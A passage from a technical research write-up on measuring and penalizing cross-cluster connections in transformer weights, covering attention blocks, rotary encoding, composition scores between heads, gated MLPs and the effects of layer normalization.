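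In Morrow's runs on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text, AdamW moved some heads substantially along these directions, while plain gradient descent almost entirely avoided them, as the theory predicts. Morrow also tried resetting the queries and keys to a balanced form every 200 steps, which had no effect on the loss. A similar reset could make the entry-based graph less arbitrary. If the QK matrix has separate blocks that share no singular values, each balanced channel falls inside one block. But the reset requires a matrix decomposition every time the penalty is evaluated.

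It is simpler to use the blocks, which no basis change inside the head can affect. Their norms also stay the same when the coordinates of one cluster rotate among themselves. Training doesn't even have to compute the 768 × 768 matrix, because the squared norm of a block is

‖W_Qᵃ (W_Kᵇ)ᵀ‖² = Σ (G_Qᵃ ∘ G_Kᵇ), with G_Qᵃ = (W_Qᵃ)ᵀ W_Qᵃ and G_Kᵇ = (W_Kᵇ)ᵀ W_Kᵇ.

Here, W_Qᵃ contains the rows of W_Q that belong to cluster a, ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and the sum runs over all entries. Each G is 64 × 64. For one GPT-2 head with four clusters, computing the sum this way takes about 6 million multiplications, compared with 38 million for the full product.

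The QK matrix misses a connection through GPT-2's query bias, which adds a term to each token's score that depends only on its key. If the key matrix reads from cluster b, b can affect the attention pattern through this bias even when the QK matrix has no weight there. Adding the bias to W_Q as an extra row, labelled with the head's own cluster, includes this connection in the graph. The key bias can be left out because, as Morrow shows, it adds the same amount to the score of every token that a given position attends to, and a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output.

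### Rotary encoding and grouped queries

GPT-2 encodes position by adding a vector to the residual stream before the first layer. Tran and colleagues show that adding fixed sinusoidal vectors this way leaves the freedom inside heads unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to GPT-2's learned vectors.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides a head's query and key channels into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens:

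x_i W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d_h,

where R contains the rotations for that distance. A basis change now has to work for every R at once. Tran and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the queries and keys survive, which are rotating a pair of channels within its own plane and rescaling the pair. The matrix M in the example above does neither, so RoPE rules it out. For a head with 64 channels, the number of free parameters in the queries and keys falls from 4,096 to 64.

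*GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make models easier to store at low precision, doesn't use the remaining query–key rotations because there are too few of them to help. They are still enough to distort a graph built from individual weight entries. Rotating one pair of channels by 45 degrees lowers the C of an identity matrix from 1 to 0.5. Giving both channels of a pair the same label fixes that problem, but heads can still be rescaled. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that, even with RoPE, multiplying all of a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant leaves the model's function unchanged. If the penalty pools all the heads of a layer into one matrix, this rescaling makes some heads count more than others.

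RoPE also complicates the block-based graph, because each distance has its own QK matrix. Averaging over distances gives a simple answer. For each pair of channels p, let q_pᵃ be the sum of the squared query weights from cluster a, and let k_pᵇ be the sum of the squared key weights from cluster b. If each pair's angle takes all values equally often, independently of the other pairs, the average squared norm of the block is

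½ Σ_p q_pᵃ k_pᵇ.

Rotating a pair changes neither sum, and rescaling it multiplies one sum by the same factor that divides the other, so neither of these remaining freedoms changes the score. The score is also faster to compute than the GPT-2 version. The average is only a rough approximation for the slowest pairs. In a head with 128 channels and the standard settings, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn, so a short text covers only a small part of that turn.

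RoPE does not affect the values and outputs, which keep their full freedom to change basis, as Tran and colleagues and *Same Function, Different Gradients* note. A graph of individual value channels is therefore as arbitrary with RoPE as it is in GPT-2, and the OV blocks are still the better choice.

Grouped-query attention restricts the freedom in another way, because several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that, without RoPE and outside special cases, the only continuous freedom left is one pair of basis changes per group. Changing the basis of one head's queries requires a matching change to the shared keys, and therefore to the queries of every other head in the group.

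Morrow works this out for Llama-2-70B, which has 64 query heads per layer in eight groups, with 128 channels per head. Grouping lowers the number of free query–key parameters per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and RoPE lowers it further to 1,024. The weights of newer models are thus less ambiguous than GPT-2's, though sharing keys and values also ties heads together, which affects how they can be clustered.

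### Two clusters, one softmax

Using blocks solves the problem of arbitrary channels, but even a perfect block score doesn't keep two clusters apart. Suppose a head's QK matrix is block-diagonal, so that queries from cluster A match only keys from A, and queries from B match only keys from B. The OV matrix is block-diagonal too. Both matrices have C = 1. The head's score for each token is then a sum of two parts,

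s = s_A + s_B,

and one softmax turns these sums into attention shares.

Suppose the head attends to two tokens, and cluster A gives them scores of 2 and 0. If cluster B contributes nothing, the attention shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If B adds 2 to the second token's score, both totals are 2 and each share is 0.5. When the first token has a value of 1 in cluster A and the second has 0, B's contribution reduces the amount A receives from 0.88 to 0.5, although no weight connects the two clusters.

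Even a small contribution from B lowers the first token's share. If B adds 0.5 to the second token's score instead of 2, the share falls to 0.82, and if it adds 4, the share falls to 0.12. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to all of a position's scores leaves its softmax unchanged, so B has this effect only when its contributions differ between tokens. A cluster that always contributed equally to every token's score would therefore be harmless, but the head would also be of no use to it.

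The leak comes entirely from the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and block-diagonal OV matrices would keep the clusters separate. An ablation doesn't freeze the patterns, so removing B from the head above raises the first token's share of attention from 0.5 to 0.88, and A receives a signal it may never have received in training.

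A circuit studied by Gao and colleagues suggests that trained models rely on this competition between scores. It counts how deeply a Python list is nested. A first head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context. A second head compares the result with a fixed score, called an attention sink, and responds only if the nesting is deep enough. Softmax acts as the threshold, so a contribution from another cluster could push the score over it. The first head's attention shares have a fixed total, so adding tokens to the list dilutes its average. The team used this to make the model fail on long lists, and the same trick worked on dense models of similar ability.

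Elhage and colleagues found related interference in one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head has only one attention pattern for everything it copies, so its uses can't be adjusted independently.

**A head's queries, keys, values and outputs must all belong to one cluster to remove the leak.** If the queries or keys of a head in cluster A also read from cluster B, B can change what A receives. If the head's values read from B or its outputs write to B, it carries information directly between the two clusters.

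This requires a different score from the within-cluster share of the QK matrix, which adds up all the diagonal blocks. For a head assigned to cluster c, only one block should count:

C_QK = ‖W_Qᶜ (W_Kᶜ)ᵀ‖² / ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖², C_VO = ‖W_Vᶜ W_Oᶜ‖² / ‖W_V W_O‖².

The identity QK matrix with two clusters, which scored a perfect 1 before, scores 0.5 here because half of its weight belongs to the wrong cluster. If both new scores reach 1 and all the head's channels are in use, none of the head's four matrices has any weight outside cluster c. The scores don't depend on the basis inside the head. With RoPE, the distance-averaged formula can replace the first one.

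In a model with grouped-query attention, all the heads in a group use the same keys and values, so they must all belong to the cluster that those keys and values read from. Llama-2-70B has eight groups per layer, so at most eight clusters can have attention in any one layer. In a model where all heads share a single set of keys and values, each whole attention layer must belong to one cluster.

The constraint also prevents a single head from selecting tokens by combining information from two clusters. An ordinary head can, for example, attend to nouns (information in cluster A) that relate to chemistry (information in cluster B). Two separate heads, one attending to nouns and the other to chemical terms, can't fully replace it, because the sum of their outputs differs from the output of a head that attends mainly to tokens with both properties. The language models that Golechha and colleagues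 fine-tuned had no penalty on attention, so their results don't show how much losing this ability would hurt performance.

The one-way penalty suggested earlier, which lets B read from A but not the reverse, would avoid part of this drawback. Heads that write to A would have to read only from A, but heads that write to B could still combine the two kinds of information.

Assigning whole heads is practical in language-model training, at least with a method that doesn't penalize weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in every layer for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish could update only the reserved parameters and the embeddings, which both languages shared. The model also processed some of the English text with the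 reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest learned to work without them. The heads could still read from the whole residual stream. The study supports treating the whole head as a unit for removal, but it doesn't test whether a clusterability penalty could produce the same separation.

### Gated MLPs

GPT-2's MLP neurons each apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum. Llama and many other recent models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two signals:

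output = (swish(x W_gate) ∘ (x W_up)) W_down,

where swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e^(−z). The gate controls how much of the "up" signal passes through, and W_down writes the product to the residual stream.

This raises the same problem as attention, because one factor can come from another cluster. Suppose a neuron's up signal comes from cluster A and equals 1, and its output goes back to A, but its gate input comes from cluster B. A receives 1.76 when the gate input is 2, nothing when it is 0, and −0.24 when it is −2. B can therefore scale, block or reverse a signal that starts and ends in A.

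Separate labels for each matrix would hide this, as they would with W_in and W_out. The neuron needs the same label in all three matrices, so that the gate's connection to B counts as a cross-cluster edge.

A neuron is a better-defined unit than an attention channel. *GaugeQuant* notes that a rotation of the MLP's hidden units can't be fully absorbed into the weights, unlike a rotation of the value channels, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplying a neuron's up weights by a constant and dividing its down weights by the same constant still leaves the MLP's output unchanged, with no change to the gate. Neighbouring neurons can also belong to different clusters because each has its own gate, whereas all the channels of a head share one softmax.

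Small cross-cluster weights can have a larger effect in a gated neuron than in an ordinary one, because the up signal multiplies any change in the gate's output. Suppose the gate's input from A is 2 and the up signal is 10. A signal of 1 from B, arriving through a gate weight of 0.1, raises the gate's output by 0.11 and the neuron's output by 1.1. Without the multiplication, the same signal would raise the neuron's output by only about 0.11.

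A score for gated neurons can take this into account by multiplying the three kinds of weight, as the QK blocks do for queries and keys. Let g_j, u_j and d_j be the sums of neuron j's squared gate, up and down weights, and let the superscript c mark the part that connects to the neuron's own cluster. Then

C_gated = Σ_j g_jᶜ u_jᶜ d_jᶜ / Σ_j g_j u_j d_j.

Rescaling the up and down weights leaves this score unchanged. It is also stricter than scoring the three matrices separately. If each neuron has 96.6% of its squared weight inside its cluster in all three matrices, C_gated is only 0.90.

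## Using whole attention heads as nodes

If all of an attention head's channels have to belong to one cluster, the graph can have one node per head instead of one per channel. An edge then runs from each head to any later head that reads what it wrote. Heads in the same layer have no edges between them, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

Multiplying the writer's matrix by the reader's removes the residual coordinates from this graph, as it does for other virtual weights. Each edge's weight is a composition score, a normalized measure of the size of that product.

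Each MLP can also be a single node, so GPT-2 small has 144 head nodes and 12 MLP nodes. But if four clusters share the 12 MLPs equally, each cluster has an MLP in only three layers. Splitting the MLPs into neurons avoids this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, so a whole MLP can be a very coarse unit. Mixture-of-experts models divide an MLP into smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Each expert can be a node. The router that chooses the experts also reads the residual stream, so it needs edges too.

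### Three scores for each pair of heads

An earlier head can affect a later one through its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues define a score for each. With vectors written as rows, OV₁ for the earlier head's OV matrix, and OV₂ and QK₂ for the later head's matrices, the scores are:

| Composition | Score | What the earlier head can change |
|---|---|---|
| Query | ‖OV₁ QK₂‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖QK₂‖) | What the later head looks for |
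| Key | ‖OV₁ QK₂ᵀ‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖QK₂‖) | Which tokens match |
| Value | ‖OV₁ OV₂‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖OV₂‖) | What the later head moves |

All the norms are Frobenius norms. If the earlier head writes along a single direction and the later head reads along a single direction, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. For example, if the earlier head writes along (3, 4) and the later head reads along (1, 0), the score is 3/5.

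Different edges between heads can implement the same behaviour. An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, for example by predicting "table" after the second "cat" in "light cat table water light cat". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An et al., 2024) describes two ways to build one. With key composition, an earlier head records the previous token at each position, and the induction head attends to the position where "cat" is recorded, which is that of "table". With query composition, an earlier head attends from the second "cat" to the first and writes the first one's position into the residual stream, and the induction head uses this to attend to the next position. A penalty that counted only one type of edge could therefore push a model to use the other.

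The scores meet the demand that function-preserving rewrites leave a graph unchanged. If an orthogonal matrix U rotates the stream, OV₁ becomes Uᵀ OV₁ U and QK₂ becomes Uᵀ QK₂ U. Their product is

Uᵀ OV₁ U Uᵀ QK₂ U = Uᵀ (OV₁ QK₂) U,

because U Uᵀ is the identity. A rotation doesn't change a Frobenius norm, so the numerator and denominator both stay the same, and the other two scores work the same way. A basis change inside a head cancels within its QK or OV matrix before any score uses it.

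Two unrelated heads still get a nonzero score by chance. If we rotate one matrix at random relative to the other, the expected squared score is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, regardless of head width. For d = 768, the typical score is 1/√768, or about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimate this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtract it.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports strong key composition between one first-layer head and several induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. It also reported that most pairs of heads scored below the random baseline, but a bug was later found in the code that produced the chart of these scores. The corrected chart supports the main finding and shows more composition. Two induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

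Anyone computing these scores quickly could repeat the bug. The code swapped the order of two matrices in a product before taking its Frobenius norm. Swapping them preserves the eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0], AB is zero but BA has a Frobenius norm of 1.

### Scores for MLP neurons

A neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so its composition score with a later neuron is the absolute cosine between the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector. At a width of 768, random vectors would again typically score about 0.036. Among the roughly 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers of GPT-2 small, about 1.7 million would exceed three times that value by chance, so a cosine of 0.11 is not evidence of a connection.

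Training doesn't require listing these pairs, because a penalty depends only on the total for each pair of clusters. The sum of the squared cosines between two groups of neurons can be found by multiplying two 768 × 768 matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. One matrix is built from the writers' output vectors and the other from the readers' input vectors. Building these matrices for all the neurons takes about 43 billion multiplications.

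Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the residual stream by reading information and writing out its negative. A component that erases another's output has a high score with it, so the graph joins the two. This is reasonable for a clusterability penalty, because removing the erasing component would leave a signal that later components don't normally receive.

### What a penalty on composition would do

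GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads in each, so it has 9,504 head pairs and, at three scores per pair, 28,512 scores. A penalty could assign each head to a cluster and maximize the share of the squared scores that falls within clusters.

The penalty shouldn't subtract the random baseline, although doing so helps researchers find unusual pairs. Overlap at the chance level still carries signals. For example, if a later head's queries read 64 random directions with equal weight, they pick up a twelfth of the squared size of whatever an earlier head writes.

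To lower the cross-cluster scores, training has to make each cluster write in directions that the other clusters don't read. If all these scores reach zero, the subspaces that each cluster writes to are orthogonal to those that the other clusters later read from. These subspaces don't have to align with the stored coordinates or be equal in size.

This is less restrictive than labelling every residual coordinate. The 768 dimensions could, for example, consist of six parts of 128:

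- one part for token information, which every head can read but none writes to
- one part for output, which every head can write to but only the unembedding reads
- one private part for each of the four clusters

All the cross-cluster composition scores would be zero. In the shared-node graph, each of the two common parts would need a cluster label, and the penalty would count every other cluster's use of it against the model.

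The cost is moderate. Let M be the earlier head's output matrix times the later head's query matrix, which is only 64 × 64. The squared numerator of the query score is then

The squared Frobenius norm of the product of an earlier head's OV matrix and a later head's QK matrix is ‖OV₁ QK₂‖² = Σ (G_V M) ∘ (M G_K), where the sum is over all entries. Here M is the product of the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's query matrix, G_V = W_Vᵀ W_V uses the earlier head's value matrix, and G_K = W_Kᵀ W_K uses the later head's key matrix.

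Each score takes about 3.7 million multiplications, and all 28,512 take about 105 billion. GPT-2's layers use about as many to process 1,200 tokens, so with batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens, the penalty would add less than 1% to the computation in each training step.

Normalizing the scores creates a loophole. Suppose a head writes with strength 1 along the only direction that a later head reads, which gives a score of 1. If the first head also writes with strength 10 along a direction that nothing reads, the score falls to 0.1, but the later head still receives the same signal. Leaving out the norms closes the loophole, though heads with large weights then dominate the total.

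No published study appears to have trained a language model with a penalty on composition scores, so claims about its effects on loss and separability rest on reasoning rather than experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys training methods that make features, weights or attention patterns sparse, but none of them acts on composition. The penalty of Liu and colleagues doesn't either, because it applies to individual weights.

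Two related methods restrict attention in other ways. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that making a trained model's attention sparser concentrated the computation for a task in a few heads and edges while preserving the original pretraining loss. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) builds restrictions into the architecture by keeping what attention writes separate from what the MLPs write and offering four levels of mixing between heads, from none to an ordinary dense matrix. A clusterability penalty would instead leave the dense matrices in place, and training would determine how much mixing remains.

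### Narrow channels that whole-matrix scores miss

Penalizing composition scores is useful only if they reflect actual communication between heads. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested this on heads in GPT-2 small whose interactions were already known. Given a prompt such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A mover head copies a name from the text, and several inhibition heads in earlier layers steer it away from the repeated name.

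The scores were often no higher for pairs of heads known to interact than for random pairs. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found a similar problem when it ran the model and measured how much each earlier head contributed to a mover head's attention scores. Many heads had high values, and the known connections didn't stand out. Running the model on data is therefore not enough to make whole heads informative as nodes.

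One possible reason is that sharing a single direction barely changes the score. If two heads each use 64 directions equally, their score is only 1/8 (0.125) even when the later head reads exactly the directions that the earlier one writes. If they share just one direction and the rest overlap at random, the score rises from 0.036 to 0.039, a difference that is easy to miss among thousands of pairs.

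Merullo and colleagues solved this by using singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and scoring each component separately. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero), one component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, and a head that detects duplicate tokens connected to the inhibition heads' values through two components. No component stood out in their example of key composition, from a previous-token head to an induction head.

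To test whether the components mattered, they also measured how much more attention the mover head gave to the correct name than to the repeated one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head usually lowered this measure by 7–14%, though it had little effect for one of the four heads. Keeping only the highest-scoring component of each inhibition head lowered the measure from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The strongest signal a head writes may therefore be unrelated to a particular connection.

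The evidence is weaker for connections that nobody has already studied. The team could find much of the circuit around a known inhibition component using the weights alone. They also found a new component, in head 8.3, that composed strongly with the mover head, but deleting that component changed the measure by less than 0.01. The head seems to find words that fit the current context, such as "pork" after "eating", but adding its signal to the residual stream had inconsistent effects on the mover head. A high score is therefore evidence of a possible path, but not of which capability uses it.

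Narrow channels are a serious problem for a penalty because training could make two clusters orthogonal except along one direction needed for low prediction loss. For a pair of heads with 64 equally strong directions, the score would then be 1/64, or about 0.016. That is less than half the chance value, even though the channel still works at full strength.

Dividing the largest singular value of the product by the largest singular values of the two matrices would give a more sensitive score. This score is 1 in the same example, compared with about 0.55 for two random sets of 64 directions. It depends only on the strongest channel, so it would need to supplement the ordinary score.

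Using the singular components themselves as nodes would require 9,216 nodes for the OV matrices alone. Component nodes suit the analysis of a finished model better than training. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition can rotate their components into each other, so small changes in the weights can produce completely different nodes.

Merullo and colleagues suggested scoring the query and key matrices separately but didn't test it. With rotary position encoding, these scores would need the same averaging over token distances as the QK blocks.

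### Is a head the right unit?

Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are active beyond the sentences about John and Mary, in ordinary text where the model has to avoid repeating an item, as in "serotonin, dopamine, and…". Three components of these heads together formed a space that the model used to track positions in a list. By choosing the right point in this space, they raised the model's accuracy at naming the missing one of three objects from 64% to 86%. Assigning these heads to a cluster for one subject would therefore affect lists on every subject.

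According to *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a substantial fraction of the heads in trained models are redundant, and removing them hardly affects performance. Normalized composition scores give these redundant heads as much weight as essential ones.

A few heads can nevertheless control a specific behaviour. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, searched the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B-it for those whose output best matched a vector representing French. They selected five, all in the later layers, and reversed the sign of their output. On 3,188 questions in French, the share of answers in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%.

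This result supports using heads as units for control more than as units for removal. Reversing a head's output pushes the model away from French, whereas deleting a cluster only removes its contribution. The model answered in English after the intervention, but it may still have known French. Su and colleagues also chose the five heads using text, so a graph built from weights might not group them together.

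To test whether the same heads appear each time a model is trained, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared independently trained copies of 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each smaller model and five of each model the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts.

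Heads in the middle layers matched worst. In one eight-layer model, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the agreement, because each head is compared only with its best match, and even unrelated attention patterns have some similarity since attention shares are never negative. Longer prompts lowered similarity further. The study compared where heads attend rather than what they write, so two heads could match well and still have different composition scores.

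Middle-layer heads also differed most from others in their own layer, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although these correlations were small and noisy. So the heads whose labels matter most may be the hardest to find again in a new copy of the model. A list of heads for a capability, or a partition learned from one model, can't simply be reused for another.

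Fixing the labels before training avoids part of this problem, since untrained heads are as interchangeable as untrained neurons. But each cluster could still end up with different capabilities in different runs, so researchers would have to identify them each time.

Bali and colleagues found that replacing Adam with AdamW, which adds a separate weight-decay step, made heads more consistent across copies of the deeper models and of those without MLPs, with almost no change in prediction quality. The residual stream was more stable than the heads throughout, but this doesn't favour residual coordinates as nodes. The similarity measure ignores rotations, so copies that share the stream's geometry may still store it in different coordinates.

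### When a capability occupies part of a node

Removing a node removes everything it does. In GPT-2 small, each head has 0.2% of the non-embedding weights and each MLP has 5.6%. If a capability uses only one of a head's 64 components, deleting the head also deletes the other 63. If it uses 100 neurons spread over several MLPs, deleting those MLPs also deletes thousands of unrelated neurons.

Researchers can remove part of a head by setting one singular value of its OV matrix to zero. Merullo and colleagues did this and then split the result back into value and output matrices, so the edited model ran normally. Researchers can also remove individual neurons from an MLP. The head-level graph doesn't show which part of a head or MLP to remove, because it represents each one as a single node.

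A penalty on this graph wouldn't separate the capabilities either. Suppose a head handles both chemistry and cooking, and reads from and writes to only its own cluster. Its cross-cluster scores are zero, so the penalty does nothing to move the two capabilities into different heads.

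## Accounting for layer normalization and the scale of weights

The edges of a weight graph need to reflect how strongly one unit affects another, whatever the nodes are. Stored weights can misrepresent this because the size of a single weight is partly arbitrary. A network can often enlarge one weight and shrink another without changing its output. Layer normalization also lets clusters affect each other even when no edge connects them, because it divides their activations by a shared value.

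### Rescaling neurons to lower the penalty

A ReLU neuron can be rescaled by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant. As shown with the small layer in the first section, this changes the n-cut but not the output, so training can lower the penalty by rescaling neurons.

Suppose neuron 1 reads only from its own cluster but writes to both clusters, while neuron 2 reads from both clusters but writes only to its own. All these weights are 1, so C is 0.67 in both matrices and the n-cut is 0.67. Now multiply neuron 1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and do the reverse for neuron 2. Both cross-cluster weights shrink to 0.1, while each neuron has one within-cluster weight of 10. C rises to 0.9999 in both matrices and the n-cut falls to 0.02, although the output for every input is unchanged.

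*Clusterability in Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that removes this freedom after each gradient step. It goes through the hidden layers in order and does the following for every neuron:

1. Combine the incoming weights and the bias into one vector, and compute its length x.
2. If x is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2/x, so that the vector has length √2.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by x/√2, which cancels the effect of step 2 on the output.

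The order of the layers matters because step 3 changes the incoming weights of the next layer. If x is zero, the neuron produces no output, and step 3 deletes its outgoing edges. The target of √2 keeps the benefits of He initialization, a standard way to choose starting weights for ReLU networks. In the example, the algorithm turns both versions into the same network, with a C of 0.75 in each matrix and an n-cut of 0.59.

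Giving all neurons the same incoming length has a side effect. A neuron that barely affects the output then counts as much in the incoming matrix as an important one. A product score like the one for gated neurons avoids this. Let i_j and o_j be the sums of neuron j's squared incoming and outgoing weights, with the superscript c for the part inside its own cluster:

C_neuron = Σ_j i_jᶜ o_jᶜ / Σ_j i_j o_j.

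Rescaling a neuron leaves each product unchanged, so no separate normalization step is necessary. The example scores 0.5 before and after the rescaling.

The algorithm works directly on the MLP blocks of a transformer with ReLU neurons, but GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. GELU's output doesn't scale in proportion to its input. It turns 1 into 0.84, but 10 into almost exactly 10 rather than 8.4. Rescaling a GELU neuron therefore changes the model, so running the algorithm on GPT-2's stored weights would change it too. Researchers can instead run the algorithm on a copy of the weights that they use only to compute the score. They still need a correction like this because GELU behaves almost like ReLU for large inputs, so training could lower the penalty by rescaling neurons with little effect on the model's predictions.

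### Folding the gains into the weights

Normalization layers have learned gains that also affect how much a weight matters. Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a gain. For convolutional networks that use it, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* scales the weights in the same way, using a running estimate of the standard deviation. If a kernel slice has an L1 norm of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the gain is 2, the edge weight is 0.9 × 2/0.5 = 3.6. This is exact once training ends, because batch normalization then uses fixed statistics. Elhage and colleagues explain that it becomes a fixed linear transformation that can be merged with the neighbouring weights.

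LayerNorm computes new statistics for every token, so only part of it can merge. For a reading matrix W with bias b,

LN(x) W + b = x W′ / σ + b′, with W′ = P D_γ W and b′ = b + βW.

Here, σ is the standard deviation of the coordinates of x, D_γ is a diagonal matrix of the gains, β is the learned shift, and P subtracts the mean. To compute W′, we multiply each row of W by the gain of its residual coordinate and then subtract each column's mean from its entries. A graph should take its edges from W′, with only the division by σ left to account for.

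Unless the gains are folded into the weights, training could raise C by moving the strength of some connections into the gains. Suppose coordinate 1 feeds neurons 1 and 2, coordinate 2 feeds only neuron 2, and all three weights are 1. C is 0.67. Dividing coordinate 1's weights by 10 and multiplying its gain by 10 raises C to 0.99 without changing the neurons' inputs. Folding the gain into the weights returns C to 0.67.

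In GPT-2 small, each layer has one set of 768 gains for the query, key and value matrices and another for the MLP input. A final set applies before the unembedding. If the model uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, folding the final gains into the unembedding makes its weights differ from the embedding's, so the graph needs two edges between each token and coordinate.

Subtracting the mean creates many small edges. Suppose a neuron reads one coordinate of GPT-2 small with weight 1. After centring, it also reads each of the other 767 coordinates with weight −1/768. With four clusters, 576 of these coordinates lie outside the neuron's cluster and account for 38% of its total absolute weight, but only 0.1% of its squared weight. Together, these small weights matter, since raising every coordinate in another cluster by 1 lowers the neuron's input by 0.25. They would contribute substantially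 to an n-cut based on absolute values but barely affect C.

Ashkboos and colleagues move the centring into the writing matrices. If everything the embeddings and blocks write has a mean of zero, the residual stream does too, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm. The small edges then appear in the writing matrices instead. Requiring a mean of zero within each cluster would remove these edges, but it would also remove one dimension per cluster rather than one in total. Models trained with RMSNorm don't have this problem.

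Folding is exact if the normalization comes directly before a reading matrix, as in GPT-2 and Llama. It is less straightforward in other designs:

- **Normalization after the addition.** In the original transformer, each normalization acts on the sum of a block's input and output. Its result is the new residual stream, so the gain scales the skip connection as well as the next reading matrix, and can't merge with that matrix alone.
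- **Normalization of a block's output.** Some newer models normalize what a block writes before adding it to the stream. Multiplying W_out by its gains gives the edges the right proportions, but their overall size remains arbitrary, because multiplying all of W_out by 10 has no effect on the output.
- **Normalized queries and keys.** Some models also normalize each head's queries and keys before comparing them. The gains can merge into the QK matrix, but the two divisors change from token to token, so the matrix determines each score only up to a positive factor. These divisors cause no leak if the whole head reads from a single cluster.

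Even in GPT-2 and Llama, one kind of rescaling still has almost no effect on the model's output. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the blocks write by the same constant rescales the whole residual stream, and the next normalization cancels the change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor that prevents division by zero. If the writing matrices have more cross-cluster weight than the reading matrices, training could lower the n-cut by shrinking all the writing matrices in this way. Scoring each type of matrix separately, as suggested earlier for the imbalance between matrices, prevents this.

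### A divisor that all clusters share

After folding, RMSNorm still divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole stream:

y_i = x_i / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d).

Suppose a stream has four coordinates, two in cluster A and two in cluster B. B's coordinates are always 1, and no weight connects the clusters. The table shows what happens when A's coordinates change.

| A's coordinates | Divisor | A after normalization | B after normalization |
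|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3 | 2.236 | 1.342 | 0.447 |
| 0, 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 1.414 |

Raising A to 3 cuts B's normalized values by more than half, and deleting A raises them by 41%. The size of this effect depends on each token's residual stream values, so even a perfect n-cut doesn't rule it out.

The divisor scales all of B's coordinates by the same factor, which preserves their proportions, but the outputs of later components don't generally scale by that factor. A ReLU neuron with an input weight of 1 and a bias of −0.8 outputs 0 when its input is 0.447, 0.2 when it is 1, and 0.61 when it is 1.414. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if both grow by a factor of 1.414, the score doubles. If a head's scores for two tokens change from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0, the first token's share of attention rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

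Deleting a cluster thus changes the inputs of every remaining cluster, at every normalization and for every token. If four clusters contribute equally to the stream's squared length, removing one enlarges the others' normalized values by about 15%. Removing a cluster that supplies 90% of the squared length would make them more than three times as large. Large imbalances occur in real models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium increases the length of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. Deleting a cluster that contains the responsible heads could therefore make everything else at that position about seven times as large after normalization.

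Baroni and colleagues also measured how much LayerNorm's divisor matters when a single head is removed. For each head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream and compared the resulting change in the correct token's score with an estimate that kept the original divisor. The estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

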